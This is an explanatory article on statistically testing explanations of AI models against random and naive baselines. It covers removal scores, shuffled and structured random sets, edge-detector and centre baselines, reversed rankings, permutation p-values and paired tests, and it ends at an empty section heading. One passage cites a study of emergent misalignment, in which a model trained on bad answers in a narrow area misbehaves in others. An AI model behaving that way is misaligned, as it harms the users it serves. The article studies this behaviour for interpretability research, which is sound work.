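# Testing Whether Explanations of AI Models Beat Random and Naive Baselines

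## What does it mean to test an explanation against a random one?

Explainable AI, or interpretability, is the study of why AI models produce the outputs they do. Most current models are neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of arithmetic using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, learned from data. Anyone who has the model can read its weights, but they do not reveal why it labelled one film review positive or one photograph a zebra. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce an explanation from a model, such as a ranking of the words in the review or a property of the photograph.

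Explanation methods return an explanation whether or not the model is any good. A method that ranks words, for example, will rank them even for a model whose weights are random numbers. To test an explanation against random ones, the tester builds baseline explanations of the same form, either at random or with a trivially simple rule, then scores them all on the same measure and checks whether the real one scores better.

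### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its importance to the model's prediction. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the attribution as a list of numbers, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classes as positive. An attribution based on the model's attention weights, internal numbers that set how much the model draws on each word, ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. Another, based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's internal representation changes slightly, ranks "a" and "movie" highest. For images, the features are pixels or patches, and the attribution is usually a heatmap.

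A concept explanation names properties that a model relies on, instead of marking places in the input. If a model labels a photograph "zebra", a feature attribution would mark the pixels on the animal's flank, while a concept explanation would give the property "striped". Concepts come from the model's intermediate layers and can recur across many inputs, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *Unifying VXAI*. Researchers usually represent a concept as a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce while they process an input.

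The same review distinguishes three more kinds of explanation. An example explanation is an input, such as a loan application changed just enough to turn a refusal into an approval. A white-box surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the complicated one. A natural language explanation is a written justification. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks also offer circuits as explanations. These are small sets of a network's components that supposedly do a particular job.

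These explanations are hard to grade because usually nobody has the right answer to compare them with. The right answer would be an account of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation is supposed to supply. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people who could judge such an account would already understand the model and would not need it. A badly trained model might rely on the word "a", and an attribution that picks "a" would then be correct, even though most readers would prefer one that picks "gorgeous". Dembinsky and colleagues likewise point out that when a heatmap looks wrong, a viewer cannot tell whether the explanation or the model failed.

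Researchers can sometimes know in advance which features matter, by building artificial data or a model simple enough to read. Comparing explanations with some kind of reference answer is the most common approach in the review, used in 119 studies. But when the reference is a set of words or regions that human annotators marked, the result tends to show how well the explanation matches people's expectations.

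### Faithfulness and removal scores

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Earlier work often conflated the two. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is persuasive but unfaithful.

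An explanation may be random even if it makes its users better at their work. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve.

The usual way to measure faithfulness without human judges is to change the input. Deleting the words that an attribution ranks as important should change the model's output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the standard names for the two scores. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's prediction falls when the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those features are kept. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

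In Basu and Chakraborty's worked example, the model gives a full film review a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text a score of 0.50, so the review's words add 0.28. With only "gorgeous seductive" left, the score is 0.72, which means the two words keep 0.22 of that 0.28, or 79 per cent. Without subtracting the empty-text score, they would seem to keep 92 per cent.

Removal scores rely on the assumption that each part of an input contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. If two words carry the same information, deleting either one may leave the model's output unchanged because the other is still there, and both then look unimportant.

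When an explanation names concepts, it is unclear how to remove them for the test. An experimenter can delete a word from a text, but "striped" has no single place in a photograph. Experimenters commonly set the concept's value inside the model to zero. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) objects that this works only if it erases the concept completely and leaves every other concept unchanged, and neither is guaranteed.

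### Why a raw score means little

The 79 per cent figure alone doesn't show whether the explanation is good. The review contains another word of praise, "witty", and a pair that included it might have kept nearly as much. A large fall after deletion is just as hard to interpret, because removing words generally harms the model's output, whichever words they are.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives a clear example from models that classify defects on silicon wafers. The experimenters removed pixels in the order of a heatmap's ranking and averaged the model's score as they went, so a lower average means a better heatmap. On one network, Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, got 0.486, while removing pixels in random order got 0.498. On another, Grad-CAM did worse than random order, with 0.544 against 0.508. Attention rollout, a method that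 builds its heatmap from attention weights, got 0.221 where random order got 0.480. Comparing only the two methods would have shown that rollout did better than Grad-CAM, but not that Grad-CAM's ranking was little or no better than random on this measure.

Basu and Chakraborty found that raw scores can also mislead for written chains of reasoning, where the test removes whole steps. For one Llama model answering common-sense questions, the raw comprehensiveness score was high, at 0.95, but the selected steps beat only 19 per cent of random selections. For Gemini 3 on mathematical word problems, the raw score was lower, at 0.73, but the steps beat 56 per cent. The raw score and the random comparison gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 combinations of model, task and measure, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those 53. These counts, unlike the Llama scores, depend on the thresholds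 Basu and Chakraborty chose for a pass, which were 0.5 for the raw score and 55 per cent for the random comparison.

Part of the damage comes from the strangeness of what is left. "Gorgeous seductive" is not a sentence, and a photograph with a grey hole in it resembles nothing in the training data. The fall in the model's score therefore mixes the importance of the missing part with the oddness of the altered input, a problem that *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) traces through several attempted repairs. The choice of filling matters as well. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to what the experimenter puts in place of the missing pixels. (That paper uses "baseline" for the filling, a different sense from the baseline explanations here.)

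Random explanations of the same size help because they are tested in the same way as the real one. If the tester deletes three words of a five-word review in every case, the harm from deleting three words, whichever they are, affects both sides of the comparison. But this only partly solves the problem. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unwanted words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the share of random sets that the same pair, "gorgeous" and "seductive", beat fell from 92 per cent to 68 per cent.

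### The null hypothesis

Statisticians usually start such a comparison with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the tester hopes to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that the explanation is no better than one drawn from a stated baseline. For the film review, it is that the two words selected using attention are no better than two words drawn at random.

The tester then needs a test statistic, a number that measures how well an explanation does, such as the share of the prediction that remains when the model is given only the chosen words. Computing it for many random explanations gives the null distribution, the range of values that chance alone produces. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Testers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is small, by convention often below 0.05. The p-value is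 not the probability that the explanation is wrong, and it does not measure how far the explanation beats the baseline, which is the effect size. With enough data, even a tiny advantage can have a very small p-value.

In the worked example, Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random pairs of words, and attention's pair beats 46 of them, which they call a win rate of 92 per cent. The other four did at least as well, so the p-value is about 0.1 by the usual formula. It could hardly have been much lower, because five words make only ten pairs, and attention's own pair should turn up in about five of the 50 draws and count as a tie. One short text cannot give strong evidence, however good its explanation, so testers need many texts. Basu and Chakraborty use 500 from each dataset.

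They also checked whether human judgement could have replaced the test. For three language models, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they measured the correlation between an attribution's win rate and how much its chosen words overlapped with the words human annotators had marked as decisive. The correlation's absolute value was below 0.04 for every model. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one.

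### The dead salmon

At a threshold of 0.05, about one worthless explanation in twenty passes the test by chance. Someone who separately tests 20,000 network components that have nothing to do with the question should expect about a thousand false positives. Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, and a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon made it famous.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a whole dead salmon into a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they had wanted to test the scanner before a study of humans. They didn't use the data until one of the group, who was running a seminar on the proper analysis of scans, wanted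 an example of improper analysis.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygenation, and the software divides the scanned volume into small cubes, or voxels. Bennett and colleagues tested each voxel for a difference between the periods with photographs and the periods of rest, using a threshold of 0.001, much stricter than 0.05. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Noise alone should put about eight voxels past that threshold, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together, so a small cluster is not surprising. They then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the chance of any false discovery, and the other limits the expected share of false discoveries among the findings. No voxel passed with either correction, even at a lenient setting of 0.25.

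The poster appeared at the Human Brain Mapping conference that June, and by September Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) had described it to readers in other fields. It mattered because many researchers were skipping the correction. In the longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI papers in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had applied one, as had only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session. Scientific American later reported the group's estimate that the share of published studies without correction had fallen from between 25 and 40 per cent to 10 per cent, and suggested that the salmon poster may have contributed.

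Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research now has its own "dead salmon". They use the term only for cases in which a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system that certainly lacks the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. Their simplest example is a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. An uncorrected analysis of its activations still found components that correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive.

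Méloux and colleagues describe a limit to the analogy. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the false finding in the salmon, and it would remove those correlations too. Other false findings in AI survive the correction because the effects are large compared with chance and disappear only in comparison with a randomized network. This is partly because the dead fish's brain received no information from the photographs, whereas a network with random weights still passes on much of the information in its input, and a method can find that information there. Méloux and colleagues also warn that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, which they see as a deeper problem that no correction solves.

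AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can make as many scrambled copies as they like of the system they study. This gives them another null hypothesis besides the one in the film-review example. They can compare the real explanation with random explanations of the same model, or with what the same method produces for a randomized model.

### The significance check

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts the measures proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups. Comparisons of this sort belong to the group called the "significance check", which statistically tests whether an explanation is "meaningfully different from random or naïve baseline explanations". A naive baseline can be a fixed procedure with no randomness. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in a picture without using the model, and an attribution method that cannot beat it is of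 little use. The review places the check under fidelity, its word for faithfulness.

The review lists fifteen studies for the check, as does the online catalogue maintained by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Removal scores have 75 studies. The review included only publications that introduced a new measure or a variant of one, and its last database search was in January 2025, so neither figure measures how often researchers use a method. The category is also apparently broader than its name suggests, covering plain comparisons with a baseline as well as tests that yield a p-value. One of the fifteen is the paper by DeYoung and colleagues that introduced ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models, and Basu and Chakraborty criticise that benchmark for having no statistical test.

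Even a plain comparison with a random explanation provides a point of reference, which most of the other measures lack. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that few of the 41 groups of measures come with any threshold for a good explanation, and they recommend random or naive baselines where no benchmark exists.

Thirteen of the fifteen studies concern feature attributions, including one that trained a classifier to tell real explanations from random ones. The other two concern concept explanations and compare the relevance or activation scores of real concepts with those of random concepts. The review found no studies of explanations by example, white-box surrogates or natural language explanations. According to the review, the check could "in principle" extend to these types, though each may need its own formulation.

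## What should count as a random or naive explanation?

To show that an explanation beats a random one, researchers must first decide how to generate the random explanations. The choice matters because the same attribution can easily beat one baseline but only tie with another.

Suppose a model classifies an invented ten-word film review, "The plot drags, but the lead actor is utterly magnificent," as positive. An attribution gives "magnificent" a score of 0.50, "utterly" 0.20, "drags" 0.10 and "but" 0.08, and the other six words share the remaining 0.12. The tester keeps the two top-ranked words, "utterly magnificent", deletes the rest, and measures how much of the model's prediction remains.

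### Random scores, shuffled scores and random sets

The simplest baseline gives every feature a random score. For example, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) draw a number between −1 and 1 for each pixel in *XAI-TRIS*, a set of artificial images in which the important pixels are known. An attribution that beats these scores is probably not pure noise.

But random scores can differ from real ones both in which features score highest and in how unevenly the scores are spread. In the film review, the top two words hold 70 per cent of the total score. If the tester drew ten scores evenly between 0 and 1, the top two would hold about 35 per cent. The difference in spread affects any measure that uses the scores themselves, such as the share of all importance that falls on the correct pixels. Such measures give more extreme results, good or bad, when the scores are concentrated, so a concentrated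 attribution can beat nearly all the random ones through lucky placement.

Shuffling removes this difference. The tester keeps the attribution's own ten numbers and assigns them to the words in a random order, so only the placement changes. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026), a study of ways to split words into tokens, uses the same two controls for a different purpose. One assigns roots to words uniformly at random, and the other shuffles the real assignments, which keeps common roots common. The gap between them measures how much the uneven root frequencies could explain by themselves. A tester of attributions can likewise run both baselines and explain any gap between them by the spread of the scores.

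This test uses only the two top-ranked words, so the spread of the scores does not matter. Random scores, shuffled scores and a random pair of words are equivalent baselines here, because each gives the 45 possible pairs an equal chance. The random set must still be the same size as the explanation's. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) selects random pixels by, in effect, tossing a weighted coin for each one, which matches the size only on average. That hardly matters with thousands of pixels, but with ten words and a one-in-five chance for each, it would select exactly two words only 30 per cent of the time.

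Beating random pairs rules out that any two words would have done as well, but it doesn't show that the attribution picked these two because the model relies on them. The two words are also rare, adjacent content words that come last, and any one of these properties might be enough to beat most random pairs.

*XU-RS* (2026) is unusually clear about this limit. It compares the effect of masking the top-ranked token in an exam question with the average effect of masking 20 randomly chosen ones, and notes that the random tokens match the real one in number and in the masking operation, but not in meaning or position. It does exclude punctuation and formatting labels from the random pool. Restricting the pool also makes the film review a harder test. Removing "the", "but", "the" and "is" leaves six words and 15 pairs. An attribution that only avoided function words would beat many of the original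 45 pairs but have no advantage over the remaining 15.

### Random sets that keep the structure

"Utterly magnificent" could appear as a phrase in a real review, but most random pairs, such as "plot is", could not. Only nine of the 45 pairs consist of neighbouring words. The real pair might therefore win partly because it leaves the model with more natural text. Basu and Chakraborty match their random sets for size but not for adjacency, so their win rates don't rule this out. A tester can rule it out by drawing only neighbouring pairs, but a single review then provides very little evidence because it has only nine such pairs, including the real one.

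Structure makes a much bigger difference in images. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and an unstructured random heatmap scores each one independently, so its top-scoring pixels are scattered almost evenly over the picture. Suppose an object covers a fifth of the picture, and the tester measures what share of a heatmap's top 9,000 pixels fall on it. For random heatmaps, the share is very close to 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. A heatmap with 22 per cent on the object would beat practically all random heatmaps.

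Many real heatmaps consist of blobs. A blob of 9,000 pixels placed at random may miss the object or cover most of it, and one that happened to land slightly well would look highly significant compared with randomly scattered pixels. An unstructured random heatmap is therefore easy to beat when the measure rewards finding the object. A random region of the same size and compactness is a fairer baseline. If the real heatmap beats it, lucky placement is no longer a likely explanation, although a tendency to place the blob in the middle of the picture still is.

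Randomly scattered pixels are a much harder baseline to beat when explanations are judged by how far the model's score falls after pixels are removed. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) masked pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. At first, random masking lowered the score faster than masking in the order given by real heatmaps, but the difference faded as more pixels were masked. Three attribution methods that pick isolated pixels also did consistently better than three that pick adjoining ones. Masking isolated pixels apparently disrupts the network regardless of what those pixels show.

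The same study tried to separate the effect of scattering the masked pixels from the effect of their location. It masked random pixels within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This did more damage than either following Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking, which suggests that location and scattering both contribute. The separation is only approximate, because changing how scattered a fixed number of pixels are also changes the area they cover.

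### Naive rules

A naive rule gives one fixed explanation for each input, so it yields no null distribution. The tester instead compares the attribution's average score over many inputs with the naive rule's, to find out whether the attribution does anything the rule could not.

For text, the simplest naive rules select words by position. On this review, "keep the last two words" selects exactly "utterly magnificent", so the attribution only ties with a rule that doesn't use the model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attributions for BERT also tend to favour certain positions, mostly towards the end of the input. Basu and Chakraborty found gradient attributions that ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest. It therefore makes sense to test rules that keep words from either end.

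An attribution that ties with the rule may still have value, because reviewers often save their verdict for the end and a model may rely on it. To find out, the tester needs reviews in which the praise comes early. If the attribution beats the rule on those reviews, position alone cannot explain its success, though the type of word might.

A second rule keeps the rarest words. In the film review, it would probably keep two of "drags", "utterly" and "magnificent", so it would share at least one word with the attribution. *TAME* (2026) shows how much rarity can matter. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in a narrow area starts to misbehave in others. Masking the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest attribution scores almost eliminated the misalignment in two model families, while masking a random 40 per cent did not reduce it.

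That clearly beats a baseline of equal size. But the scores also correlated at 0.68 with how improbable each token was under the original model. In both models, words that set the tone of an answer seemed over-represented among the high-scoring tokens. Among tokens that were about equally improbable, these words were still over-represented in Llama, typically by a factor of almost 1.9. In Qwen the factor was only about 1.1, so low probability largely explained the pattern there.

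A tester can account for rarity in the random draws instead of using a rule. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies what language models learn during training, draws random tokens that match the real ones in frequency, length and type, and loosens the criteria when no token fits. This works better for long texts. In a ten-word review, matches run out at once because hardly any other word is as rare as "magnificent".

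For images, the equivalent of the position rule is to always point at the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. In the pointing game, a common test of heatmaps, a hit means that the heatmap's highest point lies on the object. According to *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), always pointing at the centre scores 69.6 per cent on one standard collection of photographs, while deconvolution, an established attribution method, scores 67.5 per cent on one network and 68.6 on another. On a harder subset of the same photographs, the centre scores 42.4 per cent, slightly below deconvolution. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found the centre "surprisingly" accurate and switched to a more demanding version of the game.

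Other rules copy the guesses people might make. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tests how well people can predict which of several covered patches matters least to part of a network. Its baselines include choosing the patch furthest from the centre, the one that hides the least of the main object, and the one people are least likely to look at.

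Edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in brightness, are the strongest of the common rules for images. Hooker and colleagues say any attribution method should at least beat random rankings and one such detector, the Sobel filter. In *XAI-TRIS*, the Laplace filter, another edge detector, beat nearly every attribution method when the shapes changed position against a smoothly varying background.

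Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a reason to take this baseline seriously. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. In all three cases, five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average pixel. The presence of a watermark in a test photograph explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance. A comparison of the first two training sets showed that at most 3 per cent was explained by whether the watermark had carried information about the animal. The Laplace filter and the raw pixel values produced much the same pattern.

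The edge detector and the raw pixel values are not interchangeable baselines. When the experimenters reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the picture and its edges stayed the same. Two of the methods still gave the watermark extra importance, as an edge detector does. Two others now gave it less importance, as the raw pixel values did. A tester who had used only an edge detector would have missed this resemblance to the raw pixel values. Beating both baselines would rule out edges and brightness as the source of an attribution's success, but not another property of the picture, such as texture.

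### The reversed explanation

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose a baseline that is neither random nor a general rule. They compare an attribution with its own reverse. The reversed attribution uses the same scores but gives the highest to the feature that ranked lowest, the second highest to the next lowest, and so on. Their example turns the scores 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 into 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. For the film review, "magnificent" would get the lowest score and a word like "the" would get 0.50. The Quality Gap Estimate, or QGE, is the difference in quality:

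QGE = quality of the explanation − quality of its reverse

The tester can measure quality with almost any metric for scoring attributions. In most of the experiments, the tester keeps the top-ranked features, sets the rest to zero, records the model's output for the predicted class, and averages that output over every possible number of kept features.

Comparing opposite orders is an older idea, and the new step was to use the gap between their results as a general substitute for random draws. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) replaced pixels in small photographs with noise in three orders: highest-ranked first, lowest-ranked first, and random. The model's score fell fastest when the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first. Researchers now call the two opposite orders "most relevant first" and "least relevant first", as *A Consistent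 and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) explains.

QGE's purpose is to save computation. Ideally, a tester would compare an explanation's quality with that of every possible explanation, but there are far too many to score. Using one random explanation takes little computation but gives a noisy comparison, and averaging over many takes much more. QGE needs only two quality scores, one for the explanation and one for its reverse. Eiras-Franco and colleagues reason that if an explanation scores much better than its reverse, many random ones probably fall between them, and that if the gap is small, the order of the features hardly matters.

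They first checked this on two datasets small enough to score every possible ranking. One has ten features, like the film review, so it has 3,628,800 rankings. The other has nine features and 362,880 rankings. For five inputs from each dataset, they measured how often QGE ordered two rankings the same way as the original quality score. On the ten-feature data it did so for 85 per cent of pairs, equivalent to a Kendall correlation of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement). On the nine-feature data the correlation was 0.74. Subtracting the average score of random explanations required more than six random draws to do as well. QGE's advantage was larger among the best explanations.

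On larger text and image datasets, Eiras-Franco and colleagues sampled 10,000 random rankings for each of 25 inputs and compared QGE with a single random draw. QGE raised the Kendall correlation by 0.05 to 0.21. For ImageNet, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15 when the features were 32-by-32-pixel blocks, but only 0.02 to 0.04 for single pixels. The gain also varied by quality measure, from above 0.35 for two other faithfulness measures to below 0.01 for a third, which is known to give unstable results.

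In a last experiment, Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested reliability, meaning whether a measure stays steady under slight disturbances of the input or model and reacts to severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, QGE raised the reliability of the removal-based measure from 0.58 to 0.80 on small pictures of clothing and from 0.63 to 0.85 on ImageNet. It made no significant difference for two measures of how well a heatmap locates the object.

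These results support QGE over a fresh random draw for every explanation. They are less convincing for ranking several explanations of the same prediction, because a tester could use the same random draws for all of them. This would subtract the same number from every score and leave their order unchanged, so the agreement with the original scores would be perfect, even with a single draw. More draws would still help to estimate the average random score.

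QGE's zero point is also less informative than it looks. Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that the gaps for all possible rankings centre on zero, and they read a positive gap as above-average quality. The gaps centre on zero by definition, though, because QGE compares each ranking with its reverse. If a ranking has a gap of 0.1, its reverse has a gap of −0.1.

An explanation with a gap of zero can still score better than a random one. Suppose the model classed the film review as positive whenever it contained either "utterly" or "magnificent". A ranking with "magnificent" first and "utterly" last would give a positive result at all ten steps, from one kept word to ten, while a random ranking would do so at about seven on average. But the reversed ranking, with "utterly" first, would also give a positive result at all ten, so the gap would be zero.

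Without a null distribution, the tester has no win rate or p-value for a single input, and no scale for judging the gap. On the ten-feature data, the quality scores of all possible rankings had a standard deviation of 0.191 for the fully trained model and 0.001 for an untrained one. A gap of 0.002 would be trivial for the trained model but large for the untrained one, and QGE alone doesn't show which case applies. The tester could find out by scoring many random rankings, but that would require the computation that QGE avoids.

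A random ranking is as likely to beat its reverse as to lose to it, so over many reviews the tester can still count how often the explanation's ranking beats its reverse and compare that count with what coin tosses would give. But the reverse is often easy to beat. A ranking that only put function words last would usually beat its reverse, which puts them first. Reversal does at least preserve structure, since a heatmap made of blobs becomes something like its photographic negative rather than scattered specks.

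Measuring accuracy as features are removed can also make a reversed explanation look better than it is. Hooker and colleagues built artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed features starting with the uninformative ones, the worst possible order. The model's accuracy still fell fairly quickly, because the altered inputs were unlike its training data. When they retrained the model on altered data, accuracy held up until they began removing the informative features. This effect can narrow the measured gap between a good explanation and its reverse when the model isn't retrained.

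*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two reference points for removal tests, a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find. The search takes a lot of computation for a photograph, but for the film review the tester can score all 45 pairs of words and see where "utterly magnificent" ranks.

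## How is the test computed, and what makes its p-value wrong?

Once the tester has chosen a baseline, the basic test ranks the real explanation among random ones. It has four steps:

1. Choose a test statistic, such as the fall in the model's score after removing the top-ranked features.
2. Compute it for the real explanation.
3. Draw B explanations from the baseline and compute the statistic for each in exactly the same way.
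4. Count the baseline explanations that do at least as well as the real one, and compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of baselines at least as good) / (B + 1)

Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo p-value because the null distribution comes from random draws instead of a formula. The tester should fix B in advance, since anyone who keeps drawing new baselines until the p-value falls below 0.05 will sometimes get a significant result for an explanation that is no better than random.

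The added 1s count the real explanation as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis holds, the real explanation is another draw from the baseline, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. With 20 draws, its chance of coming first is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With 100 draws, the smallest is 0.0099. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the same formula and notes that it is valid for any B, so a small B only makes the test less able to detect a good explanation.

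Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving out the ones added to the numerator and denominator produces too many false positives. They often found this mistake in published genetics research. With 20 random draws, the formula without the ones gives a p-value of 0 to an explanation that ranks first and 0.05 to one that ranks second, so both pass at the 5 per cent level. An explanation no better than random ranks first or second 2 times in 21, which makes the false positive rate 9.5 per cent instead of 5.

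### All 220 sets, or 99 random ones

Suppose a model scores loan applications from 12 columns of data, and an attribution ranks income, existing debt and late payments highest for one applicant. There are only 220 ways to choose three columns out of 12, so the tester can try them all. For each set, the tester replaces the applicant's three values with average ones and records how far the model's score moves. If four other sets move the score at least as far as the top-ranked set does, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (219 + 1), or 0.023. The calculation involves no random draws, so another tester would get the same number. The smallest possible p-value is 1/220, or 0.0045.

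Suppose the tester draws only 99 random sets. Each draw has a 5 in 220 chance of doing at least as well as the real set, because it can also turn up the real set. On average, 2.25 of the 99 draws will do so, and if two do, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. But about one time in ten, none do, and the p-value is 0.01. About one time in 13, five or more do, and the p-value is at least 0.06, so the explanation fails a test it would have passed under full enumeration.

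When draws can repeat, the formula also gives p-values that are slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth calculate exact values for a similar case, with 252 possible arrangements and 100 random draws. If no draw does as well as the real arrangement, the exact p-value is 0.0080 instead of 0.0099, and if five do, it is 0.0574 instead of 0.0594. They recommend drawing without repeats where possible, because this makes the test more sensitive. Repeats hardly matter for longer inputs, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 words from a text of 100.

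Excluding random sets that overlap with the explanation's set makes the test invalid. Suppose the loan model relies only on late payments, and a worthless explanation method picks three columns at random. A quarter of the time, its picks will include late payments. None of the non-overlapping sets can then include that column, so the worthless explanation scores higher than all of them and gets the smallest possible p-value. The false positive rate is therefore at least 25 per cent.

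Permutation tests create their baselines by shuffling the observed data. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) gives the general condition for these tests to be valid, which is that the permitted shuffles form a group. This means that leaving the data unchanged counts as a permitted shuffle, every permitted shuffle can be undone by another, and any two in a row have the same effect as a single permitted shuffle. Some researchers used only "balanced" shuffles, which are intuitively appealing but do not form a group, and their tests gave too many false positives.

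### From one input to many

A single applicant shows little about an attribution method. With many inputs, the tester usually subtracts the baseline's score from the real explanation's score on each input and tests whether the differences tend to be positive. Deleting three words does more harm to a short review than to a long one, and pairing the scores removes much of this kind of variation between inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that when language models are compared on the same questions, pairing and averaging over repeated answers can together reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

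Suppose the real explanation beats the baseline by 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2 percentage points on six reviews and loses by 1 and 3 points on two others. The mean difference is 4.4 points. The paired t-test divides that mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of reviews. This gives t = 2.47.

The sign test uses only the number of wins, six out of eight, and finds how often eight fair coin tosses would give at least six heads. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Here those ranks total 32 out of a possible 36, and only 7 of the 256 possible patterns of plus and minus signs give a total of at least 32.

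The paired permutation test flips the signs of the differences between real and baseline scores, recomputing the mean difference each time. Flipping a sign is equivalent to swapping the labels "real" and "baseline" on one input. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) defines the null hypothesis as the scores being independent of those labels.

| Test | What it assumes, besides independent inputs | One-sided p-value in the example |
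|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Roughly normal differences, or many inputs | 0.02 |
| Sign test | Wins and losses equally likely under the null hypothesis | 0.14 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Differences symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis | 0.03 |
| Paired permutation test | Real and baseline scores interchangeable under the null hypothesis | 0.03 |

The tests can disagree much more than this because they do not all measure the same thing. Suppose an explanation beats the baseline by 1 point on 70 inputs and loses by 3 points on 30. The sign test gives a p-value below 0.0001 in the explanation's favour. The Wilcoxon rank sums are almost equal, at 2,485 for the wins and 2,565 for the losses. The mean difference is −0.2 points, which slightly favours the baseline.

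Researchers also disagree about which test to prefer. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for computer scientists and engineers, Krishnamachari (2026) says that methods such as the Wilcoxon test and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, usually suit data in these fields better than the classical tests. In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) recommend dropping the Wilcoxon and sign tests for comparisons of average scores. They computed over 500 million p-values on simulated search-engine scores, half of them for pairs of systems with no true difference. With 50 search topics and a threshold of 0.05, the t-test and the permutation test gave false positives 5 per cent of the time, as they should, and the bootstrap 5.9 per cent. The Wilcoxon and sign tests generally gave too many, and got worse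 with larger samples. Tests of explanations use different scores but the same paired design, and because the data were simulated, the right answer is known.

Explanation researchers use both common tests, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test. *CASE* (2025) applies a paired t-test to the fall in an image classifier's confidence after removing the 5 per cent of the image that each attribution method ranks highest. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, uses a t-test when the differences pass a normality check and a Wilcoxon test otherwise. With only about ten pairs, as in that study, the check may detect only large departures from normality.

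Comparing each explanation with the average of many random ones reduces noise, but it can invalidate the sign test. Suppose each explanation lists nine of the 12 loan columns, and the model relies on just one column. A random set of nine includes that column three times in four, so a random explanation beats the random average on about three-quarters of inputs. With enough inputs, the sign test would pass a random method almost every time. The Wilcoxon test would too, though it would need more inputs, because the differences are not symmetric. The t-test is safe because the mean difference is still zero. Comparing each explanation with a single random draw keeps the sign test valid.

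### Many tests at once

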